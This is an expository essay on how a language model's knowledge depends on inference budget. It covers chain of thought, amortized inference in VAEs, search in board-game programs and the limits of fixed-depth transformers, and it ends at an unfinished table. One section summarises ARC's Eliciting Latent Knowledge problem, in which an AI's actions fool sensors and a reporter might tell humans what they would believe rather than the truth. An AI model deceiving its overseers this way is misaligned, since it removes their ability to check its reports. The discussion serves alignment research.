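# What a language model knows at once and what it knows after thinking

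## Models that answer at once or think first

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. When asked a question, it can answer immediately or write pages of working first. The two answers often differ, so anyone describing what a model knows has to specify how much working it may write before answering.

The number 8,633 is not prime, but someone in a hurry might say it is, because quick checks rule out 2, 3, 5 and 7 as factors. Trial division settles the question by trying each prime in turn, up to the square root of the number, until one divides it exactly. The square root of 8,633 is a little under 93, and the first prime that divides it is 89, the last prime below that limit: 8,633 = 89 × 97. Finding these factors means trying 24 primes, though checking them takes only one multiplication. *Products of 2 successive primes*, a page of the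 On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, lists 8,633 among the numbers whose two prime factors are neighbouring primes. The smaller factor of every such number is the largest prime below its square root, so trial division succeeds only at the last prime it needs to try.

The example is awkward because each failed division is evidence for the wrong answer. Before any division, "composite" (not prime) is the better guess, since about seven in ten four-digit numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are composite. Of the four-digit numbers not divisible by any prime up to 13, about six in ten are prime. Of the 1,070 not divisible by any of the 23 primes up to 83, 1,061 are prime. The number 8,633 is one of the nine exceptions, so a careful reasoner one division from the end should be 99% confident that it is prime.

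Suppose that a language model can list the primes and do the division and multiplication this requires. When does it know that 8,633 is composite? One could say that it knew from the start, since it had all the arithmetic it needed, or that it knew only on reaching 89. One could also say that it knew if it would have agreed when shown 89 × 97. Counting the steps doesn't help, because the count depends on the method. Trial division takes 24 steps, but Pierre de Fermat's method, which looks for a difference of two squares, works on the first try: 93² − 8,633 = 16 = 4², so 8,633 = (93 − 4)(93 + 4).

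### From one token to a chain of thought

Models read and write tokens, which are words, fragments of words or groups of digits. To produce a token, the network sends the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which does a fixed series of calculations on the output of the layer below. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. It produces a probability for every possible next token, and sampling means picking a token at random according to those probabilities. A direct answer is one the model must give without writing any reasoning first. For "Is 8,633 prime?", a direct answer can take a single forward pass, from which the model samples "yes" or "no".

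The chosen token then stays in the text, and the model reads it on every later pass. This is why a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working toward an answer, is useful. When the model divides by 11, it can still read the result of dividing by 7. But a wrong first token, chosen too early, also stays in the text and can cause errors in what follows.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested how answering at once affected the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's models of the time. They asked 500 yes/no questions of each of three kinds: whether a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of one-way flights connects two cities. GPT-4 opened with "yes" or "no" about 96% of the time, and its accuracy averaged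 16.6%. When its answer was wrong, it went on to justify it. For instance, it said 9,677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677, but when asked in a fresh session whether 13 divides 9,677, it correctly said no. Across the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when asked about them separately. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced the error rate on primes to 10% or less.

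In that experiment, the questions about prime numbers are weaker evidence than those about senators and flights. Every number on the list was prime, so the right answer was always "yes" to the first question and "no" to the follow-up about a divisor. A model that merely leaned toward "no" would get the first question wrong and the follow-up right without knowing anything about factors. For the senators and flights, the wrong answer was "yes", and the model had to switch to "no" to reject its own claim.

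Companies have since released reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, gives its length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Users of those models see a token count and at most a summary, not the raw text. They can adjust the amount of reasoning with an effort setting, whose lowest value on some models is "none". That value is becoming less common among top models. OpenAI still offers it on GPT-6.1 Terra, but the lowest value listed on its *GPT-6 Astra* page is "low".

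Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone further. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request to disable thinking on Fable 5.2 returns an error. Writing the opening words of the model's answer, once a handy way to force a direct one, also returns an error. Telling the model to answer without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. Users can't force it to think either, because Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as soft guidance, with no level that guarantees thinking on a given request. The only firm limit is a cap on total output. An experimenter who wants to compare a model's direct answer with its considered one therefore needs a model that allows both, which rules out some of the strongest models available.

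Sampling adds another complication, because the same question can get different answers on different tries. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that finds a factor of 8,633 on one try in ten has a pass@10 of about 65%. That score is informative because random guessing would rarely find a factor. Pass@10 is not informative for the yes-or-no question of whether 8,633 is prime, because ten coin tosses would score 99.9%.

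Researchers can also look inside a model by training a probe, a small classifier that reads some piece of information from the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) describes earlier work in which probes predicted with high accuracy whether a reasoning model's intermediate answers were correct. Researchers could train a probe on thousands of primes and composites and test whether it classifies 8,633 correctly before the model has written a word. Success would show that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

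### What a budget counts

An inference budget is the computation a model may spend before someone takes its answer. There are several things one could count.

Within a single forward pass, the natural unit of computation is the layer, and an experimenter can try to read off a guess from a layer halfway up the stack. Some models, called looped models, run the same layers several times before producing a token, so their computation can also be measured in loops. Chains of thought are usually measured in tokens. *LLM Complexity* (2026) generates one trace of up to 16,000 tokens per problem, cuts it at a series of lengths from 1,000 upward, and asks for an answer from each shortened trace. Because all the cuts come from the same trace, a change in accuracy reflects the extra length rather than the luck of a new sample. On 8,633, the model would be most misled if the trace were cut just after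 the 23rd division. An experimenter can also count samples, by asking the question k times and then taking a vote or letting a checker choose.

Counting total operations puts all of this on one scale. A common estimate, which *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses, is twice the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens generated. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 1,000 tokens take about 14 trillion operations. The estimate is rough because it leaves out the computation spent on processing earlier tokens, which grows as the text gets longer. It also gives the same total for one chain of 16,000 tokens as for sixteen chains of 1,000, although the long chain allows far greater serial depth (the number of computing steps that must happen one after another). Trial division splits well across separate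 chains, since 24 samples could each test one prime, but a calculation in which every step needs the previous result can't be split.

Recent papers on inference budgets tend not to specify the unit in which the budget is measured. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) considers any procedure that stays within a total budget B and plots the average score as B grows. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) ties the success rate to the model, the protocol, the tasks, the information visible, the environment, the software around the model and the budget. It treats the measured rate as an estimate for that configuration "rather than an intrinsic property of the model".

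K(b) denotes the set of questions that a model answers correctly and reliably at inference budget b, under a stated way of asking. Requiring reliability excludes answers that are right only by luck or habit. A model that calls every number composite is right about 8,633 without knowing anything about it, so a fair test would use many numbers of the same kind or ask for a factor. The definition has to include the way of asking because "Is 8,633 prime?", "Name a prime factor of 8,633" and "Is 89 × 97 equal to 8,633?" may enter K(b) at very different budgets.

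K(b) may not always grow as b increases. A model might at first classify four-digit composites correctly because it has learned that most numbers are composite, then switch to "prime" after a dozen divisions have found no factor, and return to the right answer only at the end.

### Thinking is not looking things up

A model with web search could find 8,633 in the list on the OEIS page, but the answer would then come from the page. Thinking works on what is already in the parameters and the question, while searching brings in new information, so a definition of what the model itself knows should distinguish the two. Running a program falls in between. The result of a trial division script follows from the question, but the computation happens outside the network, so it seems best to count it separately.

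Commercial effort settings can combine longer thinking with gathering more information. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a model at higher effort in the coding tool thinks longer, reads more files and does more checking, such as running tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can both think between tool calls. A score at "high effort" may therefore reflect both reasoning and reading, and it can be included in K(b) only if the experimenter has held the available information fixed.

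### Knowing everything that follows

The standard logic of knowledge sets no limit on how much an agent can compute. In this logic, an agent knows whatever is true in every possible world compatible with its information. If p is true in all those worlds and q follows from p, then q is also true in all of them, so the agent knows q. The agent therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows, an idealisation called logical omniscience. Anyone who knew the basic rules of arithmetic would also know that 8,633 is composite, and would know the factors of every 600-digit number. No real reasoner comes close, because there are infinitely many consequences and drawing even one takes time and memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) calls this the principal complaint against the approach, and notes that Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book is its founding text,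 had already seen that a person who knows p may fail to see that p entails q. Formal theories of bounded knowers try to fix the problem by taking into account the computation that reasoning requires.

### Asking a model for what it knows

This matters in practice for AI safety. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. At its core, a predictor takes the camera's view so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the video would look just as good. But ARC argues that to predict that video accurately, the predictor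 must in some sense have taken the tampering into account.

The obvious remedy is to ask the predictor what happened. The report pictures the predictor as first inferring what is going on and then turning the result into video. It adds a second output, called the reporter, which uses the same inferences to answer questions in words, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers can train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of also getting honest answers in situations where people cannot check them.

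Training on the easy cases may not be enough. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", translates the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. Another, the "human simulator", reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two give identical answers on easy cases, so the training data cannot distinguish them. Their answers differ exactly when a trick is good enough to fool a human viewer. *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

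All of this depends on what "knows" means, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition. They give informal signs instead and leave the rest to human judgement. For example, some feature of the computation tracks the fact in question, and the model does better at its own task because of that feature. They defend this approach by arguing that every proposal so far fails in cases where nobody would dispute that the model knew. That seems fair for the vault, where the model has already done the relevant computation by the time the reporter answers.

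The problem statement, though, requires a solution to run in about the same time as the original predictor, so the reporter has time to translate what the predictor has worked out but not to conduct a long inquiry. A model that writes a chain of thought fits this setup less neatly. The report describes something like it, a predictor with a "cognitive scratchspace", which could be pen and paper or a calculating device. Latent knowledge can then arise both in the model that chooses which procedure to run on the scratchspace and in the procedure itself.

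Suppose such a system is asked whether 8,633 is prime. If the reporter has to answer after one forward pass and says yes, that may be the best answer the network has, in which case the reporter is not being dishonest. After dividing by the first 23 primes without finding a factor, "prime" is still an honest and well-supported answer. After the 24th division, which finds the factor 89, it is either a mistake or a lie. So the claim that the model knew something and didn't report it is neither true nor false until someone specifies how much computation to allow. If the limit is very low, we excuse a reporter that would have found the tampering with slightly more computation, and if there is no limit, we hold it responsible for everything that follows from its data, which again requires logical omniscience.

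## The single forward pass as learned, reusable inference

A language model needs at least one forward pass to produce any answer. What it can do in that pass depends on its training, which used far more computation than any one question will. Statisticians call this amortized inference, which means training a network to approximate in a single step the result of working out each case from scratch. The term comes from accounting, where a firm spreads a large cost over the years that benefit from it. Researchers developed the idea for a kind of model in which they can measure how much accuracy the approximation loses, which is much harder to do for a language model.

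### Working out hidden causes

Many statistical models explain what people observe by something they don't. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, describe models in which the words of a sentence depend on a hidden variable, which one can picture as the sentence's topic. Call the sentence x and the topic z. The model specifies how common each topic is, p(z), and how probable the sentence is under each topic, p(x | z). Inference runs the other way, from the sentence back to the topic. Its result is the posterior, the probability of each topic given the sentence, which follows from Bayes's rule:

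p(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(x).

If cooking and chemistry are the only topics and are equally common, and the sentence has probability 0.08 under cooking and 0.02 under chemistry, then the overall probability of the sentence, p(x), is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.05, and the posterior probability of cooking is 80%. This is easy with two topics, but p(x) is a sum over every possible hidden cause. When the cause is a long list of continuous numbers that a neural network turns into a sentence, there is usually no way to compute p(x) exactly.

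Variational inference replaces the sum with a search. One picks a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, and looks for the member q that lies closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions match and positive otherwise. Computing it seems to require the posterior, which is the very thing that's missing, but an identity gets around this:

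log p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior).

ELBO(q) is the average of log p(z) + log p(x | z) − log q(z) over causes z drawn from q, so we can estimate it by sampling. ELBO stands for "evidence lower bound". It never exceeds log p(x) because the KL divergence is never negative. Since log p(x) doesn't depend on q, changing q to raise the ELBO reduces the divergence by the same amount. In the two-topic example, log p(x) is −3.00. A guess of 50% for each topic has an ELBO of −3.22, and the gap of 0.22 shrinks to zero as the guess moves to 80% cooking.

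### One encoder for every input

A separate search for each input can take a thousand steps or more. A variational autoencoder (VAE) avoids this by training two networks together. The encoder takes an input and outputs the settings of q, typically a mean and a variance for each hidden number. The decoder takes a sample from q and outputs a probability for the input. Training adjusts both networks, batch by batch, to raise the ELBO. All the examples share the encoder's parameters, so the encoder has to learn a general rule for setting q from an input. A new input then needs only one pass through the encoder.

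The encoder's guess may be worse than what a search on the same input would find. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the total loss into two parts. Let q be the encoder's guess and q* the best member of the family for that particular input. Then

log p(x) − ELBO(q) = [log p(x) − ELBO(q*)] + [ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q)],

or, in words, inference gap = approximation gap + amortization gap. The approximation gap arises because even the best bell curve may not have the shape of the posterior. The amortization gap arises because one shared network replaces the search.

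Suppose, with invented numbers, that log p(x) is −90.0 for some image, the best bell curve reaches −91.2, and the encoder's guess reaches −92.9. The inference gap is 2.9, of which 1.2 is approximation and 1.7 is amortization. More computation on this image can recover the 1.7, but recovering the 1.2 requires a different family of distributions.

Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a simplified version of the CIFAR-10 photographs. After training a VAE on each set, they put the encoder aside and searched for the best bell curve for each image separately. They couldn't compute log p(x) exactly, so they used the larger of two lower bounds. The gaps are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

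| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization gap, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | 14.75 | 37.47 | not measured |

On the hardest images, amortization accounts for over 70% of the loss. One reason is that the decoder adapts during training so that a bell curve fits the posteriors over its hidden causes fairly well, which keeps the approximation gap small. The larger encoder had 500 units per hidden layer instead of 200. Cremer and colleagues trained an encoder with no hidden layers for a fixed MNIST decoder, and its amortization gap was 43.22.

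The amortization gap depends on how a network pools its observations, as well as on size. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) analyses networks that summarise n observations by averaging them. A richer pooling method makes the gap shrink in proportion to 1/n² instead of 1/n.

### Improving on the first guess

The encoder and the search can be combined. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2019) describes hybrid methods that begin with the encoder's guess and then take a series of small steps, each in the direction that most increases the ELBO for that input. The encoder provides a good starting point, and the steps reduce the amortization gap. The paper's own method also keeps the intermediate guesses, which the earlier methods discarded, and averages over them when training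 the decoder. This consistently worked better than using only the last guess.

In an earlier paper, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018), Shu and some of the same colleagues argue that a limited encoder can be an advantage, although the work above treats the resulting amortization gap as a defect. If the encoder can fit every training example closely, both networks may overfit, meaning they learn accidents of the training data that don't carry over to new data. Shu and colleagues added random noise to the encoder's input, which forces it to make similar guesses for similar images. On new MNIST images, the average log-likelihood rose from −86.93 to −86.46 and the inference gap fell from 8.54 to 6.34. On OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters, the likelihood improved although the gap grew slightly.

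The improvements in likelihood are small, and overfitting was likely on the datasets used. But Cremer and colleagues also found that their larger encoder overfit, doing well on training images and noticeably worse on held-out ones. So a small gap on familiar inputs is weak evidence of a small gap on new ones, and a test of what a model can answer in one pass needs questions that were not in its training data.

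### Does the picture fit language models?

A language model's forward pass can be compared to the encoder, which handles every question by one learned rule, and thinking to the search that improves the guess for one question. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) makes this comparison explicitly. It describes a short correct answer as amortized inference, with the compute-intensive deliberation done during training, and thinking at the time of the question as "un-amortized inference". On this view, immediately answering "composite" for 8,633 corresponds to the encoder's guess, and trial division corresponds to the search.

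The parallel is loose, though. A VAE's decoder defines a posterior, so the error in the encoder's guess is well defined. Language models learn to continue text, and there is no agreed posterior that a direct answer approximates. Each step of a VAE's search is also meant to increase a stated objective, the ELBO. Ordinary thinking has no such objective and can even lead away from the truth for a long time, as trial division does on 8,633.

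*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the chain of thought as the hidden cause and the correct answer as the observation. The probability of a correct answer after thinking is an average over the chains the model might write. The posterior gives more weight to chains that are likely to lead to a correct answer. If half of a model's chains succeed 90% of the time and the other half 20%, the overall probability is 55%, and the first half has a posterior weight of 82%.

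This gives a real posterior and a real ELBO, but they apply to training. The encoder's counterpart is a model that receives a correct answer as a hint and proposes chains that would lead to it, so it can't help a model that doesn't yet have the answer. The direct answer is a separate quantity in this framework. One could still compare accuracy with and without thinking. If a model is right 30% of the time directly and 55% after thinking, the difference in log accuracy is log(0.55/0.30), or about 0.6 nats. Unlike an amortization gap, this difference can be negative, because thinking sometimes makes answers worse.

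Some models are built so that thinking increases a variational bound. *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that alternates between writing out a line of reasoning and adjusting a hidden vector that summarises it, and proves that this procedure optimises an evidence lower bound (ELBO). The proof depends on the model's special design and doesn't cover ordinary chains of thought.

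The gap between direct and considered answers also mixes two things that Cremer and colleagues could separate. In a VAE, the encoder and the search both output a mean and a variance, so a perfect encoder could in principle match the search. But a chain of thought may carry out computations that no forward pass of the same network could, however well it was trained. Isolating the amortization gap therefore requires knowing the best the network could do in a single pass. Training it to answer directly and measuring how much of the gap closes gives a partial answer. Whatever closes was due to amortization, but whatever remains could be due to the network's limits or to poor training.

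### Board games with and without search

Board games are a cleaner test because the goal, winning, is clear and the same network can play with or without a search. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, has a network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search simulates possible continuations. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated, runs the network on that position, and updates the estimates for the moves that led there. The program then favours the move it explored most often.

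In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the raw network, which played its most probable move without searching, an Elo rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the rating was 5,185. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, and a lead of 2,130 points implies odds of more than 100,000 to 1. Still, the raw network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144.

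Chess programs can choose a move with a single network pass, a search, or something in between. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two programs of the same general design, each in three forms. The first form plays the move that the network rates most probable, which takes one pass. The second uses only the network's estimate of who is winning, so it has to evaluate the position after each legal move, or about 30 positions. The third, which is the strongest, runs 400 search simulations.

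| Tournament Elo | One pass | One pass per legal move | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Both programs improve at every step, but Leela looking one move ahead is nearly as strong as AlphaZero with a full search. The comparison is rough because their networks and training differ, but it shows that a better network can make up for a great deal of search.

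### Moving conclusions into the forward pass

AlphaGo Zero's training uses this deliberately. The program plays against itself, searching before each move, and the search usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match those from the search and its estimate of the winner matches the result of the game. The next round of search uses the improved network and finds still better moves. A later network can therefore find in a single pass some of the moves that an earlier one needed 1,600 simulations to find.

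Some conclusions transfer only late in training. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders much later than they expected, since ladders are among the first things human players learn. A ladder is a forced chase that can run across the whole board. A plausible explanation is that judging a ladder requires following the chase move by move, which is easy for a person but awkward for a network that has to judge the position at once.

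Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of a strong chess search a single network could learn. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million online games, for 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15 billion evaluations and would take about 24 years on a single processor. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the evaluations. Few of the positions in a new game appear in the training data, so the network can't simply recall their evaluations.

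The transformer solved 95.4% of the chess puzzles, while Stockfish, at the same 50 milliseconds per move, solved 99.8%. In the tournament, the transformer was rated 2,299 and Stockfish 2,711, so Stockfish would be expected to take about 91% of the points between them. On the chess site Lichess, the transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that these ratings differ because people resign lost positions that the transformer might have failed to win, and because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

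"Chess without search" is a slight exaggeration, because the transformer runs once for every legal move, which is closer to 30 passes per turn than one. When it was winning easily, it sometimes switched between different ways to win, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among its top moves in those positions. They conclude that perfect distillation (training one system to reproduce another's results) is still out of reach, and they don't know whether larger networks would make it possible.

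In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the rate at which training can replace search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board, and tested them with searches of 1 to 512 positions. On a 9 × 9 board, using ten times as much computation in training cut the computation needed during play to about a fifteenth, at the same playing strength. Training can't reduce the search any further once it is down to a single position.

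Jones had expected computation during play to be much more effective, because a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to improve play across all positions. But training is done only once. Suppose that training takes T units of computation and all future play would take P. Ten times the training gives a total of 10T + P/15 instead of T + P, which is less once P exceeds about 9.6T. A popular model will pass that point, but a rarely used one may not. The exchange rate between training and search comes from one game on small boards. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar returns to training in Connect Four and Pentago, but that is a different measurement from the exchange rate.

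### Teaching a language model to skip its reasoning

The same can be done with chains of thought. *Sep-Latent* (2026) traces the idea to two papers by Deng and colleagues. In 2023 they trained a model that answers directly to match the internal activations of one that writes out its reasoning. In 2024 they trained a model on full chains of thought, then gradually removed the steps so that it had to do more of the reasoning internally.

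Transformers can provably learn to internalise step-by-step reasoning for some problems. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies parity, the task of deciding whether an odd or even number of k chosen bits are ones. Removing the reasoning one step at a time takes k − 1 stages of training. The paper proves that a faster schedule needs only log₂ k updates, or 6 when k is 64, after which the transformer gives the answer in a single forward pass. Realistic problems are harder, and *LoRi* (Solgi, Tian and Zhang, 2026) notes that models with internalised reasoning often do worse than models that write their reasoning out. The method in *LoRi* comes close to the accuracy of written reasoning on mathematical tests.

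In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) used two copies of Qwen3-4B, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives a question and a finished chain of thought, while the student receives only the question. As the student writes its response, training moves its probabilities for each token toward the teacher's, so it learns to answer as if it had already done the thinking. Before training, the model scored 86% without thinking and 94% with it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After training, the student scored about 92%, closing three quarters of the gap, and used roughly an eighth as many tokens as the thinking model.

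The result was very different on graph colouring, where the points of a network must be coloured so that no two connected points share a colour. This generally requires trying out combinations. The original model solved 29% of the problems without thinking and 92% with it. The student trained to skip all the reasoning solved 12%. Students trained to skip only 30% to 70% of the reasoning beat the original model with thinking by 4 or 5 percentage points, while writing much less.

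The 12% student wrote about 70 tokens, while the original model wrote about 1,500 even with thinking turned off. Because these budgets differ, the two scores don't establish that colouring can't be amortized. The students in both tasks also wrote out a solution, which gave them more than one forward pass. Still, the contrast between the two tasks fits the idea that training can absorb short, familiar calculations more easily than a long search.

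Saved reasoning can also go in the prompt instead of the parameters. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) condenses earlier reasoning into written advice and places it in the prompt of the same model with thinking turned off. On the paper's four tests of multi-step tasks, GPT-5.4-mini produced 3.0 to 5.1 times as much output with thinking on. The advice leaves the model unchanged, so in terms of K(b) the improvement comes from a different way of asking. Training the reasoning into the parameters changes K(b) itself. A question that once required a thousand tokens can enter K at a much smaller budget after the next round of training, so a statement about what a model knows at a given budget holds only for a particular version.

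The questions that models can answer without thinking get harder from one generation to the next. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a person would take to do tasks that a model can just manage without a chain of thought. That time has doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. The estimate doesn't separate distilled reasoning from other causes, such as larger networks, and some of the questions test recall of facts. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models can reason in writing. Redwood Research says the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because written reasoning has improved faster than single-pass ability.

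## What a fixed number of layers can work out

Training can move a lot of reasoning into a single forward pass, but the fixed number of layers limits how many steps in that pass can build on earlier ones. A longer question gives each layer more to process in parallel, but a 32-layer model performs 32 rounds of calculation whether the question is ten tokens long or ten thousand.

A model can get around this limit by writing an intermediate result as a token, which enters the next pass at the first layer and can be processed by every layer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. The model can therefore carry out more serial steps by writing more tokens.

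Some long calculations don't have to be done one step after another. The trial divisions that look for factors of 8,633 could all run in parallel, so if a model gets that number wrong in a direct answer, it probably isn't because the model has too few layers. Tracking five cups as someone shuffles them looks harder to do in parallel, because the effect of each shuffle depends on where the previous ones left the cups.

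### Circuits of constant depth

Complexity theorists study this limit with circuits, networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from input to output, so it counts the steps that must happen in sequence. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve when, as the input length n grows, the depth stays constant and the number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

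A transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs. Most of them translate the network into a circuit by building a small circuit for each part of a layer and then joining the layers together. The number of layers is constant, so the depth of the whole circuit is constant too. The circuit uses MAJORITY gates because attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, averages over many positions.

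The result assumes that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens, or roughly 20 bits for a million tokens. If the precision stays fixed as the input grows, transformers fall into AC⁰, a smaller class without MAJORITY gates. Unlimited precision can make them much more powerful, but no real computer has it. Extra width helps little because, according to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC⁰ unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

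Nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰, although most theorists believe that many do. The shuffled cups are one candidate. Another is deciding whether a list of one-way flights connects two cities, which GPT-4 often got wrong when it opened with "yes" or "no". A network could solve the flight problem if its depth grew in proportion to log n. It could find all the two-flight connections, join pairs of those into four-flight connections, and reach routes of a thousand flights in ten doublings. A fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of doublings, so this method fails once the routes get long enough.

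### How much a chain of thought adds

Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought lets transformers solve an arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) then asked how the range of solvable problems grows with the number of tokens a model may write. The table below gives their results, with a later improvement to the second row.

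| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | At least every problem that needs a fixed amount of memory, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A very short chain adds nothing because a circuit can test every possible chain at once and keep the one the model would have written. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are about a million chains of 20 tokens. For an input of n = 1,000,000 tokens, testing them all makes the circuit about n times larger, so its size is still polynomial in n. But there are 2ⁿ chains of n tokens, far too many to test.

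The results in the last two rows depend on an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its activations. They show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

Li and colleagues use a simple construction to show the power of long chains of thought. To imitate a circuit with T gates, the transformer writes T tokens, one for the value of each gate. On each pass it looks up the two inputs of the next gate among the earlier tokens and writes the result. This works even with a fixed number of bits of precision.

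Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on several tasks, including the cup problem, where the input is a list of rearrangements of five items. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions. Models that wrote out the running arrangement after each step solved the task. Written steps also give a model more to learn from, so the researchers trained a comparison group to predict the same running arrangements without reading them back. This group did much worse on the cup problem, but it did well at moderate lengths on addition with a fixed modulus, which lies within TC⁰. The models therefore solved the serial task because they could read their intermediate results back, as the theory predicts.

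### What the bounds leave open

These theorems describe families of questions whose length has no limit, so they can't settle whether a model can answer a particular question directly. A large enough network could store the answers to any finite list of questions. A model might have memorised that 8,633 is composite. Even if flight connections lie outside TC⁰, this only means that a given transformer must fail on some lists, which may be longer than any a user would type.

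*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit that doesn't rest on an unproved belief about TC⁰. The task is to apply a series of functions one after another, where the prompt lists the values of each function. A transformer with L layers can't apply L functions in sequence if

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads (the units that read from other positions), d is the dimension of each head and p is the number of bits of precision. With 12 heads of dimension 64 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 12,288. For a single layer the exponent is 1/16, so the theorem applies only to prompts of more than 10⁶⁵ tokens. More layers push the threshold much higher still. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) also notes that the bound describes an asymptotic regime, and turns to benchmarks to see what happens at ordinary sizes.

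The theory explains why chains of thought should help most with long serial calculations, but it gives no usable number for K(b) at one forward pass. Finding that number takes experiments, and the simplest serial inference to test has two steps.

### Two facts and the link between them

To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model has to combine the facts that the inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call the link between the two facts, here the number 86, the bridge. An ideal reasoner who knew both facts would know the answer, but a network has to find the bridge in an early enough layer that later layers can use it.

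Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this in an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 relations to other entities, which made 40,000 facts, and an 8-layer transformer trained from scratch learned all of them. The training data also contained 273,600 two-hop questions, which used only 38,000 of the facts, the practised facts. The other 2,000, the isolated facts, appeared in training only as single facts.

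The test questions were new combinations of facts, grouped by which kind came first and which came second. The last column of the table shows results for a modified model with shared layers.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Model with shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
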